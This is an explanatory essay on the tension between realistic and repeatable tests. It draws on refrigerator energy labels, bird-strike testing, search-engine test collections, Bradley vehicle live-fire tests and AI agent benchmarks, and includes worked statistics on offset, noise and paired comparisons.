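# Realism versus repeatability in testing technologies and evaluating AI systems

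## What realism and repeatability mean, and why one tends to cost the other

A realistic test resembles the conditions in which people will use a technology, including the tasks, surroundings and users. A repeatable test gives nearly the same result each time someone runs it on the same system under the same conditions. Testers generally want both but often have to trade some of one for more of the other, because the surest way to make a test repeatable is to fix the conditions that vary in ordinary life. Engineers and social scientists have argued about this tradeoff for decades, and people who evaluate AI systems now face it whenever they design a test.

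Manufacturers test household refrigerators under strict laboratory conditions, and the same models then run for years in people's kitchens. For the European energy label, manufacturers ran each model in a room at 25 °C with controlled airflow. The freezer was filled with packs that imitate food, the fridge compartment was empty, and the doors stayed closed. *Energy performance of domestic cold appliances in laboratory and home environments* (Biglia, Gemmell and colleagues, 2020) compared the laboratory figures for 124 fridges and freezers with a week of metering in the British homes where the appliances were used. On average, the appliances used 19% more electricity at home than in the laboratory.

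The difference varied too much between types of appliance for anyone reading a label to correct it by adding 19%. Chest freezers used 42% more at home than in the laboratory and fridge-freezers 26% more, while upright freezers used 22% less. When Biglia and colleagues ranked all 124 appliances by laboratory consumption and again by home consumption, 58% moved more than ten places. (That figure comes from the paper's table; its text contradicts the table by giving the share as 42%.) Some of the movement presumably comes from metering each appliance for only a week.

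Testing in homes had its own problems. Identical models sometimes used twice as much electricity in one household as in another, and Biglia and colleagues could not really explain why. Householders' estimates of door openings showed almost no correlation with the extra consumption. Compressor running time did correlate with it, but that doesn't explain the cause, because a compressor that runs longer uses more electricity more or less by definition.

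### The vocabulary

Realism, or representativeness, is how closely the tasks, surroundings and users in a test match those the system will meet in use. The same test can therefore be realistic for one purpose and artificial for another. A fridge test at 25 °C, for example, matches a summer kitchen in Seville better than a British utility room in March. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (2023), which applies ideas from social science to AI models, uses the psychologist Mark Schmuckler's division of realism into the setting of the test, the materials in it, and the responses it measures. A test can be realistic in one of these and not another, as when it uses real letters from customers but scores the answers by a rule no customer would care about.

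Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same test runs again on the same system under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when another team runs the test elsewhere with its own equipment. Suppose one laboratory measures a fridge twice and gets 300 and 301 kWh a year, and a second laboratory, whose thermometer reads a degree low, measures the same fridge and gets 320 both times. The test is repeatable within each laboratory but not reproducible between them. Neither property makes a result correct, since two laboratories can get identical figures that don't match the fridge's energy use in any real kitchen.

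In a controlled test, the tester sets the conditions and holds them fixed. A field test takes place in the conditions of actual use, which the tester does not fully set. Most tests fall between the two. The *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), on experiments with search engines and similar systems, describes a continuum from control to realism. At the realistic end, researchers study real users of an existing system, but they give up control and the ability to ask some questions. At the controlled end, the system may be artificial, and the users know that someone is studying them. The gap between test and use is the difference between a system's result in a test and its result in actual use.

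The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the terms internal and external validity in 1957, for experiments in social settings. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, applied them to research on teaching. In their account, internal validity is whether the treatment made a difference in that particular experiment, and external validity is how far the result carries over to other people, settings and ways of measuring. For tests of technology, internal validity is how well a test shows that a difference in results came from the thing being compared, and external validity is how well the result holds under other conditions. The home metering of fridges was weak on internal validity because age, room temperature, food and habits all varied at once. A laboratory can vary one thing at a time. Biglia and colleagues cite an experiment in which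 lowering a freezer's thermostat by 1 °C raised consumption by 8%, an increase that changes in a household could not explain.

Campbell and Stanley regarded internal validity as the minimum needed to interpret an experiment, and thought no experiment could completely establish external validity. They also observed that the two are "frequently at odds", because a feature that strengthens one may weaken the other. For instance, testing pupils before a new course provides a baseline for measuring what they learn, but the test may also alert them to the material, so the course may work differently on them than on pupils who weren't tested first.

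In AI evaluation, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing AI systems. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser or a command line. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, calls one attempt at one task a "trial" and advises running several because a model's output varies from run to run. This variation is worse with agents because each action changes the state of the files or services the agent is working on, so a small early mistake can grow into a failed task.

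The harness, the software that gives a model prompts, tools and memory during a test, can greatly affect the results. In another engineering post, Anthropic reported that condensing the record of earlier work was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to get strong results on long tasks. Instead, the harness had to clear the record and restart the model with written notes. An agent's score therefore measures the model and harness together, and changing either can change the score.

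Internal validity is an everyday concern here. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a post by a firm that sells evaluation software, retells a case from an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra. A newer model appeared to beat an older one at writing database queries. The newer model tended to add a clause limiting the number of rows a query returns, which happened to avoid a fault in the test harness. When Buleandra fixed the fault, much of the improvement disappeared. Repeating the test before the fix might well have produced the same higher score, even though much of the gain came from the bug.

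An evaluator who builds tasks for agents must also choose the environment in which the agents work. A frozen environment is a saved copy of websites, files or services that is the same in every run. A live environment consists of the real websites, services or people, which change between runs. Evaluation awareness, which has no equivalent in refrigerator testing, is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is.

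### Why control and realism pull apart

According to Diesing's *How Does Social Science Work?*, the psychologist Joseph McGrath sorted the methods of behavioural research into eight strategies in 1981, including laboratory experiments, field experiments, sample surveys and computer simulations. McGrath argued that no strategy can maximise more than one of three goals: precision in measuring behaviour, generality over the people studied, and realism, meaning faithfulness to an actual situation. In his view, researchers can either maximise one goal and do poorly on the other two, or compromise between two and do very badly on the third.

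Realism and repeatability tend to conflict because fixing a test condition removes both the noise it causes and its influence on the results, which are the same variation. Suppose a fridge uses 0.6 kWh a day in a kitchen at 15 °C, 0.8 kWh at 20 °C and 1.3 kWh at 25 °C, and the three kinds of kitchen are equally common. Metering the fridge in randomly chosen homes gives scattered results that average 0.9 kWh. A laboratory that keeps the room at 20 °C gets 0.8 kWh every time, but it cannot tell how much more energy the fridge uses in a warm room. Its result also understates the average use in homes, even though 20 °C is the average kitchen temperature.

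Sometimes a test misses an entire function of the product this way. The American laboratory test described in Meier and Jansky (1991), *Field Performance of Residential Refrigerators*, also keeps the doors shut. Some refrigerators have a control that starts the defrosting heater only when ice has built up. With the doors shut, no ice builds up, so the heater never runs and the test doesn't count the electricity the heater would use in a home. The test also leaves the icemaker and cold-water dispenser disconnected.

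The designers of such tests try to compensate for this. The American procedure sets the room at 32 °C, far hotter than most kitchens, to make up for the missing door openings and warm food. Making just one condition more realistic can therefore make the result less accurate. British homes in the metering study averaged about 19 °C, and the European test, at 25 °C, already gave energy figures that were too low. Cooling the test room to 19 °C with the fridge doors still shut would have matched the temperature in those homes but lowered the energy figures further. The Japanese test of the 1980s included door openings, every twelve minutes for the fridge compartment, but gave lower figures than the American one because its other conditions, mostly a much cooler room, outweighed the effect of the openings.

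Generality conflicts with realism for a different reason. To describe a fridge in use most faithfully, a researcher would follow one fridge in one kitchen for years, but the results would describe only that kitchen. To speak about kitchens in general, the researcher must visit many and spend less on each, usually by asking a few standard questions or metering for a week. Diesing gives an example of the same conflict within a single method, taken from the operations researcher Russell Ackoff. A longer mail questionnaire measures opinions more accurately, because the researcher can ask the same thing in several ways and check for careless answers. But fewer people return it, and those who do are not typical. The researcher can visit the people who did not reply, but that costs money. Much of the conflict between generality and realism comes from limited money in this way, so a larger budget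 eases it but does not end it.

Replacing invented customer letters with real ones makes a test more realistic and need not make it less repeatable, as long as every system gets the same letters. McGrath's claim is therefore too strong if it means that every gain in realism reduces precision. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* cites a later McGrath text, from 1995, for the milder claim that realism can conflict with control but does not always, and some philosophers deny that the trade-off is necessary at all. The trade-off is hardest to avoid when a condition varies in use and that variation changes the result. A tester can fix such a condition at a more typical value, but the test will still leave out the variation.

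Scoring rules raise the same difficulty as temperatures do. Anthropic describes a benchmark task about booking a flight in which Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's written policy to get the customer a better outcome than the task's designers had foreseen. This counted as a failure under the scoring rule. Benchmarks use a fixed rule so that every run is scored the same way. A human reader with the customer's interests in mind might have passed the answer, but two such readers might have disagreed with each other.

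### The arithmetic of a single score

A simple model makes it possible to say how much realism is worth how much repeatability. Write the result of a test as a sum:

score = true performance in use + offset + noise

The offset is whatever the test conditions add or take away every time. The noise varies from run to run and averages zero. If a tester averages *n* independent runs, the offset stays as it was, while the variance of the noise (its average squared size) shrinks to the variance of one run divided by *n*. The error of the averaged score is the offset plus the averaged noise. Squaring this gives the offset squared, the noise squared, and twice their product. The product averages to zero because the noise does. What remains is:

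expected squared error = offset² + variance of one run / *n*

Repeating a test helps only with the noise. The offset never makes runs differ, so a tester who sees ten results within a point of one another has learned that the noise is small but has learned nothing about the offset.

A laboratory test that has no noise but always gives a score 10 percentage points too high has a squared error of 100. In a field test where a system has a 50% chance of passing each task, a single pass-or-fail run has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is a standard deviation of 50 points. After 25 runs, the standard error, the typical distance of the average from the truth, is 50/√25 = 10 points, so the expected squared error is also 100. Those 25 field runs are therefore about as informative as the laboratory test, and 100 field runs, with a standard error of 5 points, are clearly better. Running the laboratory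 test another thousand times would not reduce its error.

The number of field runs needed to match a laboratory test is the variance of one field run divided by the square of the laboratory test's offset. If the laboratory test is off by 20 points, seven field runs are enough, but if it is off by only 2 points, matching it takes 625. Whether to prefer the laboratory test therefore depends mainly on the size of its offset, which the laboratory test itself cannot measure.

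The formula makes field tests look better than they are, partly because it assumes that they have no offset. A field test has an offset if its conditions differ from those where the result will be applied. Meier and Jansky compared the labelled energy use of 209 American refrigerators with at least nine months of metering. The refrigerators used an average of 1,009 kWh a year, about 13% less than the 1,160 kWh on the label (Meier and Jansky round this up to 15%). Nearly all of them were in northern states, where kitchens are cooler. An earlier study cited in the paper found that refrigerators in Florida used at least 20% more than the label. Someone who metered only in the north would get a realistic result for northern homes but would wrongly expect refrigerators in Miami to use less than their labels state.

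The formula also assumes independent runs. Refrigerators use the most electricity around the beginning of August, and in Meier and Jansky's data the average unit's consumption in its peak week was 40% above the average labeled consumption. Seven days of metering in August may be counted as seven runs, but they share the same weather, so averaging them does not remove its effect. Biglia and colleagues spread their metering over four periods between March and November for this reason.

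The meaning of "true performance in use" also depends on who is asking. The label accounted for 64% of the variation in consumption among Meier and Jansky's refrigerators. For an electricity company planning for a million households, most of the remaining 36% averages out, and a 13% correction fixes much of the label's error. Averaging doesn't help a family that wants to know its own bill.

### Comparing two systems

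Many tests exist to rank products, and control helps with this. The difference between the scores of systems A and B is the true difference, plus the difference between their offsets, plus the difference in noise. If the test inflates both scores by 10 points, the 10 points cancel. A laboratory can therefore rank products correctly even when its absolute scores are inaccurate.

Control also reduces the number of runs needed to compare two systems. When A and B attempt unrelated tasks, the variance of the difference between their results is the sum of their variances. Near 50% success, that is 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000 squared percentage points for one run of each. A standard error of 2 points requires a variance of 4, so each system needs 5,000 / 4 = 1,250 runs. When both systems attempt the same tasks, their outcomes are correlated because some tasks are hard for both and others are easy, and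 this shared variation cancels out of the difference. If the correlation is 0.8, which near 50% success means that the systems get the same result on nine tasks out of ten, only a fifth of the variance remains and each system needs 250 runs. A frozen environment makes this pairing easy. In a live one, A and B seldom meet the same task in the same state, because the website has changed or the customer has left.

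All of this relies on the offsets being equal. In Meier and Jansky's data, they differed even between two designs of the same product. Refrigerators with the freezer beside the fridge used about 100 kWh a year less than the label figure, whatever that figure was. For models with the freezer on top, the shortfall grew with the label figure, from about 90 kWh for a unit labelled at 750 kWh to about 190 kWh for one labelled at 1,200 kWh, by their fitted line. The offsets differ more in the British figures. A fridge-freezer and an upright freezer that both used 300 kWh in the laboratory would use about 378 and 234 kWh at home, if each followed the average for its type.

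Suppose system A scores 70 in the laboratory and system B scores 66, but in actual use A loses 15 points and B loses 5.

| | Laboratory | Loss in use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70 | 15 | 55 |
| System B | 66 | 5 | 61 |

System A leads by 4 points in the test but trails by 6 in use. The order reverses whenever the test's bias towards the worse system is larger than the true difference between the two. Here the bias is 10 points and the true difference is 6. Repeating the test cannot reveal this. With 250 paired runs, A's lead is twice its standard error, and many people would accept it. With ten thousand, the lead is beyond statistical doubt, but a buyer who relies on it still gets the worse system. A small field trial would not solve the problem either, because with 25 unrelated tasks for each system, the standard error of the difference is about 14 points, more than twice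 the 6-point gap that the trial would have to detect.

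## The case for repeatable tests

Supporters of controlled testing start from the problem that a field trial can rank two systems correctly and still leave the tester unable to say why one did better.

### Finding the cause of a difference

To compare two wing sections, engineers mount each one the same way in a wind tunnel and blow the same flow of air over it. Any difference in lift then comes from the shape. If the sections had flown on different aircraft on different days, the difference might have come from the weather, the engines or the pilots. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, use the wind tunnel to explain why tests of AI agents need matched conditions. (An LLM is a large language model.)

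In one example, two models score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, the four-point gap is evidence that the first model is better, at least in that harness. If each ran in an agent its developers had tuned for it, the scores compare two finished products, and the gap may have little to do with the models. For example, a provider's content filter may reject a request before the model answers, and the scoring rule may count that as a failed task. When the record of earlier steps grows too long for the model to read at once, the harness drops part of it, which may include a fact the model needs. One harness may repair a badly formatted command that another rejects. Even identical copies of a model can give different outputs on different serving software.

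A graphics card's test score also depends on the processor, memory and driver software, so anyone comparing cards must match the rest of the computer. In motor racing, lap times and bench tests are both valid measurements, but a lap time reflects the car, driver, tyres and strategy together, so the fastest lap doesn't identify the best engine. A test bench compares engines under a set load.

Zhu and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to state what they are comparing before they choose what to hold fixed. In a comparison of models, the prompts, memory and tools are test conditions and should be the same for every model. In a comparison of complete agent systems, they are part of the product and may differ, but every system should still face the same tasks, scoring rule and resource limits. Suppose two models are tested both ways:

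| | In a shared harness | In its own tuned harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 66 |
| Model B | 58 | 71 |

A customer choosing a finished agent would prefer the one built on model B. A company that already has an agent much like the shared harness, and only wants to replace its model, would prefer model A. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might credit model B itself with the five-point lead, although B does worse when both models use the same harness.

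The table also shows that a matched comparison supports only a narrow conclusion. Model A has an advantage in that harness, but a different shared harness might have favoured B. Zhu and colleagues concede that a reference harness is not neutral and may suit some model families better than others. A harness built around one model is an especially poor choice, because testing other models in it may mostly measure how compatible they are with the harness.

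A company can also find a cause without matching, by assigning customers at random to system A or system B. With enough customers, the differences among customers average out between the two groups. But this takes many more runs than giving both systems the same tasks, and it exposes some customers to the worse system.

### Checking a repair

Suppose an automated car has a fault that appears on average once in 10,000 km of ordinary driving. Engineers change the software, drive another 10,000 km and don't see the fault. If the fault occurs at random, the chance of driving a distance *d* without seeing it is e^(−*d*/10,000), so an unrepaired car would show no fault over 10,000 km about 37% of the time. To reduce that chance to 5%, the engineers must drive 30,000 km. On a test track where they can trigger the fault in nine runs out of ten, two runs without the fault reduce the chance to 1%.

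Assuming that the fault occurs at random makes the road test seem more informative than it is. If the fault occurs only in low winter sun at a particular kind of junction, 30,000 km of summer driving does not test the repair.

Gopiao (2023), in *Characterizing and Comparing the ADS Maneuver Execution Subsystem Performance of Two Vehicles*, describes a repeatable driving test. He gave two automated vehicles the same reference path, a list of positions and speeds, and measured how closely each followed it. This isolated the system that controls steering, throttle and brakes from the ones that detect the road and plan the route. His thesis compares the vehicles and does not test a repair, but the same method would work for that.

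Vehicle A could not exceed a sideways acceleration of 3.5 m/s² under automated control, so it ran wide on sharper or faster turns. Sideways acceleration is speed squared divided by the radius of the turn. On one of Gopiao's turns, with a radius of 18.3 m, the car would reach the limit at about 29 km/h. He tested that turn at 2.9 and 4.4 m/s², or about 26 and 32 km/h, one below the limit and one above it. An engineer who raised the limit could drive the 32 km/h turn again and see whether the car still ran wide.

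The same reasoning applies to an AI agent, except that the agent may fail only some of the time even when the task stays the same. An agent that fails 30% of its attempts at a saved task has only a 4% chance of passing nine times in a row (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04), so nine straight passes after a repair are good evidence that the repair helped. On a live website, the developer may never again see the page that caused the failure.

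A repeatable test can check a repair only if someone has recorded the conditions that triggered the fault. It also doesn't show whether the repair works under other conditions. A car that now holds its line at 32 km/h on a dry track may still run wide in the rain, and Gopiao's method would miss a fault in the cameras because it supplies the car's path. Engineers usually have to find faults on the road before they can reproduce them on the track.

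### The same test for every manufacturer

Before an aircraft engine can enter service, it must keep a required level of performance after a bird strikes it. Testers mount the engine on a rig and fire a dead bird at it from a gas cannon. A pass means little if one manufacturer faces a harder test than another, and using real birds makes it difficult to keep the tests equally hard. Budgey (2000), in *The Development of a Substitute Artificial Bird*, explained that regulators specified the bird's mass but not its species. A domestic chicken has a density of 1.04 g/cm³, while a herring gull of similar mass has a density of 0.89 g/cm³. Budgey treated the densest birds as the worst case, so a manufacturer who fired chickens probably faced a harder test than one who fired gulls. Birds' irregular shapes also make it hard to hit the intended spot. According to Flight International, testers sometimes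 attach pieces of other birds to a bird below the legal mass.

Many companies already used artificial birds, often of gelatine, for tests before certification. But each company had its own design, so a company could repeat its own tests without being able to compare the results with a competitor's. The International Birdstrike Research Group, a consortium that included Rolls-Royce, General Electric and the UK Civil Aviation Authority, wanted a common design. It measured 34 species, from house sparrows to mute swans, usually taking ten birds of each, and fitted a line relating density to mass:

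density in g/cm³ = 1.148 − 0.063 × log₁₀(mass in grams)

For a 2.5 lb (1,134 g) bird, the formula gives 0.96, about midway between the values for the gull and the chicken. A similar formula gives a diameter of 8.4 cm.

Budgey anticipated the objection that a block of gelatine cannot reproduce a collision with a real bird. He answered that a test with a real bird represents only that bird, while an engine may hit almost any species, of any age and condition. Getting a typical result from real birds would take many expensive tests, whereas the artificial bird is already designed to represent an average one.

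This answer is good, but testing with an average bird does not measure average damage. Suppose a part survives any bird with a density up to 1.0 and breaks above that. It will pass every test with the average bird, at 0.96, but a denser bird such as a chicken will still break it. Budgey also offered a stricter version based on the densest species, which represents a bad strike instead of a typical one. Someone has to decide which of the two a certificate should cover.

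The design specified mass, density and shape, based on birds without their feathers, but it did not reproduce the toughness of a bird's body or the variation in density inside it, such as between bone and lung. The group planned to measure toughness because it may matter when a fan blade slices through a bird. If gelatine splits more easily than a real bird, the test could favour some blade designs over others, even if every manufacturer uses the same gelatine. If the test is equally lenient to everyone, the regulator can correct it fairly easily by demanding a heavier bird or a higher speed, but no change to the pass mark can correct for differences in severity between manufacturers' tests.

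Later work has made the substitutes more convincing. In *Characterization of real and substitute birds through experimental and numerical analysis* (2017), Allaeys, Luyckx and colleagues found that gelatine and real birds produced similar forces on a rigid plate, a wedge and a splitter. Aircraft parts can bend or break, though, so similar forces on rigid targets don't guarantee similar damage. Another team made a silicone bird, with plastic balls to imitate the skeleton and body cavities, and compared it with a real bird on parts including an aircraft's tail fin (abstract in Improbable Research, *Implementing a Bird Imitator*, 2013).

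Certification tests still use real birds. In the NASA memorandum *Measurement of Artificial and Real Bird Impact*, Pereira, Poormon and colleagues (2026) list the variation between birds and the difficulty of launching them repeatably among the drawbacks of current practice. They suggest that authorities may accept an artificial substitute if researchers show that it produces a response similar to a real bird's.

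### Experiments that need not resemble daily life

The argument so far has treated a lack of realism as an acceptable drawback, but the psychologist Douglas Mook went further in *American Psychologist* in 1983. He argued that many experiments don't need to resemble daily life, because the researchers never meant to generalise from the laboratory to the world. Some experiments test a theory by checking whether people behave in the laboratory as it predicts. Others show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. An artificial setting may even make a result stronger evidence, for instance when an effect appears in a setting that should have prevented it.

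Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, added that resemblance can make a test of a theory worse. Suppose a road is wet and we want to know whether it rained or someone washed the road. Wet streets in a nearby town resemble the road, but someone may have washed those too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree are much better evidence of rain, although a leaf is nothing like a road. Both theories already explain the wet road, so an observation that closely resembles it will probably fit both too.

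Chow's real example is Saul Sternberg's memory experiment of 1969. People memorised one, two or four digits, then saw a single digit and said whether it was in the set. If the mind checks all the memorised digits at once, the response time should not depend on how many there are. If it checks them one by one and stops at a match, each extra digit should delay "yes" answers half as much as "no" answers, because a match turns up halfway through on average. If it checks them one by one but always finishes the set, each extra digit should delay both answers equally. Few people do anything like this task in ordinary life, but the three theories predict different results on it.

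Other psychologists defended artificial experiments in similar terms. Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, asked readers to imagine astronomy done with only the naked eye. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1982), in *The Concept of External Validity*, argued that researchers developing theories should not try to maximise external validity in any one study.

Mook's defence applies to less technology testing than it may seem to. Chow contrasts experiments that test theories with farm trials of fertiliser, which use the same fertiliser farmers will use and aim to find out whether it will raise their yields. He accepts that the results of these trials need to hold for other soils and seeds. Most product tests resemble the fertiliser trials, since buyers want to know how a particular refrigerator or AI agent will perform and have no theory to test.

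The case for repeatable tests is stronger when they measure what a system can do. If an agent breaks into a server on an artificial network, it has the skills for that attack, even if no real company has such a network. The test doesn't show how often the attack would succeed elsewhere. A failure is much weaker evidence than a success, because the agent might have succeeded with different tools or more attempts.

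### Shared test collections in computing

Researchers on search engines had adopted artificial tests two decades before Mook's article. In her slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Ellen Voorhees of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) traces laboratory testing in information retrieval (IR) to the Cranfield II experiment of 1963. Its method uses a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of questions, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each question. NIST's Text Retrieval Conferences (TREC) later applied this method on a much larger scale. According to lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), a shared collection lets other researchers reproduce a published result and compare their own results with it.

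The method greatly simplifies searching by treating any document on the right topic as relevant, counting all relevant documents as equally desirable, and assuming that searchers don't change their minds about what they want. Voorhees acknowledges these assumptions and the complaint that people disagree about relevance too much for their judgments to support an evaluation. To test that complaint, researchers obtained three independent sets of judgments for 48 TREC questions and used different combinations of them to rank the same systems. The scores changed with the assessor, but the rankings stayed much the same.

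A related worry is that assessors cannot read every document in a large collection. At TREC they read a pool of the documents that the competing systems ranked highest, so they miss some relevant ones. Voorhees reports a 1998 study by Zobel which found that the missed documents were spread roughly evenly across systems and so did not favour any one of them. She concludes that a small, fair set of judgments is better than a larger one that may be biased.

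These findings support comparisons between systems within one collection. Voorhees says that an absolute score has no meaning and that comparing scores from two different TREC collections is invalid. The experiment with assessors also tested only one of the method's assumptions. If all the assessors judged documents by topic, their agreement on the rankings doesn't show that people with work to do would rank the systems the same way. Voorhees says that techniques from the laboratory have often improved working search engines, but that doesn't show whether rankings on today's AI benchmarks hold up outside the test.

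NIST described the drawbacks of this approach in slides headed "Limits on Realism". Designing for the broadest consensus leads to generic laboratory research, which gives better evidence about causes but is harder to generalise. Observing people at work often turns up surprises, but makes it harder to learn why something happened. Voorhees defended the simplification more strongly in *The Evolution of Cranfield* (2019), arguing that the method had succeeded largely because of its limitations. Ranking documents was close enough to real searching to be informative, yet abstract enough to be inexpensive and widely applicable. In *On Test Collections for Adaptive Information Retrieval*, she used Karen Spärck Jones's term "core competency" to describe document ranking as necessary but not sufficient for users' tasks.

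### When the fixed conditions are wrong

The main objection to repeatable tests is that they can repeat the wrong conditions exactly. If a laboratory tests a refrigerator with the door shut in every run, the agreement between runs may give people more confidence in the result than it deserves.

Zhu and colleagues reply that a result should be claimed only for the conditions tested. They suggest wording such as "Under the declared reference configuration, model *m*₁ outperformed model *m*₂", with the versions of the harness, environment and scoring rule attached. Wind tunnel measurements have the same limit, since they describe a wing in the tested flow and may not hold under other conditions. If the benchmark changes, its maintainers should run some of the same systems on the old and new versions before treating the scores as one series. Zhu and colleagues also argue that a controlled test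 can use a realistic setting, because a tester can compare two systems by running them side by side on the live web in repeated paired trials.

The reply is logically sound, but readers probably ignore the limit often, although there seems to be no good count of how often. Zhu and colleagues wrote their paper because evaluators report answers to different questions under the same name, "LLM agent performance". Voorhees warned against comparing scores from different TREC collections, which suggests that some people were tempted to do it. Researchers who work with one collection probably respect its limits fairly well. But a household reading an energy label sees a figure in kilowatt-hours a year and has no reason to think about the test conditions, a room at 25 °C with nobody opening the fridge.

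Even a careful reader often has to apply a test result to conditions the test didn't cover, because the decision is about those conditions. For example, an aviation authority that accepts gelatine cylinders in place of birds in an engine test still has to judge whether they are enough like the birds the engine will meet.

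## The case for realistic tests

In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that experimenters should sample their test conditions from the world just as they sample their participants. He did not want to leave readers to judge whether a test's results would hold in actual use.

### Sampling situations

Psychologists who want to draw conclusions about adults in general test many adults and try to get a fair cross-section. Brunswik pointed out that they usually test everyone in one hand-picked situation, then write as if the result held in others. He proposed representative design, in which researchers sample situations from those in which the behaviour occurs. To study how people judge size, he had an experimenter stop a student at irregular moments in her ordinary day and ask her to estimate the size of what she was looking at. Her estimates followed the true sizes very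 closely.

In a laboratory, an experimenter normally varies size and distance independently to separate their effects. Outdoors, size and distance are correlated, since most things people look at from far away are large. People learn to rely on such regularities, and an experiment that breaks them removes information people normally use. Experimental control can therefore change the task, so that people do badly in the laboratory at something they do well every day.

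Brunswik also coined the term "ecological validity", which many later writers, including Chow, use for the realism of an experiment. Brunswik used it more narrowly to describe cues rather than experiments, meaning how strongly a cue correlates with the thing it indicates in a given environment. If dark clouds usually come before rain in some region, they have high ecological validity there as a sign of rain.

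Representative design has a direct use in testing products. Suppose a company wants to know how often an AI agent resolves its customers' requests, which come in three kinds:

| Kind of request | Share of real requests | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, with one problem | 70% | 95% |
| Order number missing | 25% | 60% |
| Two problems and contradictory details | 5% | 20% |

The agent resolves 82.5% of real requests, which come in three kinds. It scores 95% on a benchmark of clear requests and 58% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind. A random sample of real requests gives 82.5% on average, even if nobody at the company has noticed the three kinds. A tester who knew what share of real requests each kind makes up could correct the benchmark scores, but the way to learn those shares is to sample real requests.

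Sampling also picks up cases that a test's author would not think of. Fifty randomly drawn requests have a 92% chance of including at least one of the third kind. People who never imagined that kind won't include it even if they write ten thousand requests. Sampling can still miss rarer cases, since fifty requests have only a 5% chance of including a kind that makes up one in a thousand. It also can't be used for a product that nobody uses yet, because there are no requests to sample.

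### The Bradley tests

In the 1980s, American officials disagreed over how realistically to test the Army's Bradley fighting vehicle, which carries infantry into combat along with fuel, cannon shells and missiles. To estimate the damage from an enemy hit, the Army relied heavily on firing at armour and separate components and feeding the results into computer models. James Burton, an Air Force colonel working for the Secretary of Defense, wanted the Army to fire at complete vehicles, loaded with fuel and ammunition, using the weapons they would probably face in combat. A shell that makes only a small hole in an empty hull may set off the ammunition in a loaded one, which a test of armour alone cannot show.

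The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the first phase of the Army's tests in February 1986. In *Concerns About the Army's Vulnerability Testing*, GAO found that the results did not realistically show how vulnerable the vehicle was or what casualties to expect. The Army had collected too little information, left expected casualties out of its report, and set test conditions that made the Bradley look less vulnerable. According to a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *We’re Being Shortchanged on New Army Vehicle*, GAO also found that the Army had avoided shots that could have gone straight into the stowed ammunition. Under Brunswik's rule, the Army would have sampled its points of impact from the places where shells hit vehicles in combat, including where the ammunition was stowed.

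GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) records that the Army began a second phase of Bradley testing in March 1986, then suspended it because of a disagreement with the Department of Defense. Disagreement also delayed the wider Joint Live Fire programme, in which the services fired munitions at combat-loaded vehicles and aircraft. GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) reported that the programme's armour tests were two years behind schedule because of a controversy over objectives and methods.

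Advocates of modelling had practical reasons to resist live firing. A shot can destroy a loaded vehicle, so cost limits the number of shots. If the vehicle burns, engineers may struggle to tell which of several things caused the fire. Tests on bare armour plate are easier to control, and engineers can fire at the plate again from another angle. GAO conceded part of this argument. Its review of the Army's later plans, *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987), found that they did not include a statistically significant number of rounds from certain likely weapons, and that the Army meant to analyse the results with computer models. GAO also doubted that live firing would ever yield enough data to validate those models, although it thought the accumulated results could show whether revisions to a model improved its predictions.

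GAO still judged full-scale firing to have a unique advantage, because no other method let people see directly what a weapon did to its target under realistic conditions. How much the small number of shots matters depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose a certain hit sets off the ammunition 30% of the time. Ten shots have a 97% chance of showing this at least once, which is enough to alert engineers to the problem, but they give a poor estimate of the rate, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. In a passage that appears in a National Academies publication, GAO asked the Defense Department to settle the argument about purpose by making it clear that the tests existed mainly to make American systems less vulnerable and more lethal, and even a few shots can be very useful for that.

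The test results led the Army to decide to restow the ammunition inside the vehicle, according to GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987). *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*, by the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), credits Burton's tests with forcing changes to the armour and fire protection that saved American lives. Army engineers presumably already knew that ammunition explodes when hit, so the full-scale shots probably mattered because they made the danger much harder to leave out of a report.

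GAO told a House subcommittee that concern about the Bradley led Congress to order more tests of it in the defence authorisation act for 1987. The act also created a general live-fire requirement. Before a major system that protects its crew can go into full production, the military must test a version carrying its usual fuel and explosives by firing at it the munitions it is likely to face in combat. The military must pay particular attention to casualties. The Secretary of Defense can waive full-scale tests that would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

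The law's timing rule addressed another failure in the Bradley programme. A news item in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that GAO expected the Army to have procured 5,000 of its 6,882 Bradleys by the time the live-fire tests ended in 1988. A realistic test this late can lead to repairs, but it can hardly inform the decision to buy.

### Ordinary users in field conditions

Live fire testing shows how a vehicle responds to a hit. American military procurement also includes tests of how equipment performs when ordinary troops use it. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specifications, mostly under conditions they control. In operational testing, typical military users operate the system in the field under realistic combat conditions, and testers assess whether it is effective and suitable for those users. A radio can meet every specification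 and still fail an operational test because a soldier in gloves can't turn the dial.

GAO described a fault of this sort in the Army's Multiple Launch Rocket System, whose trailer for spare ammunition tipped over when fully loaded and travelling at normal speeds. A test with a half-empty trailer, or at lower speeds, might have missed the fault. The Army's test report did not adequately describe how serious the problem was.

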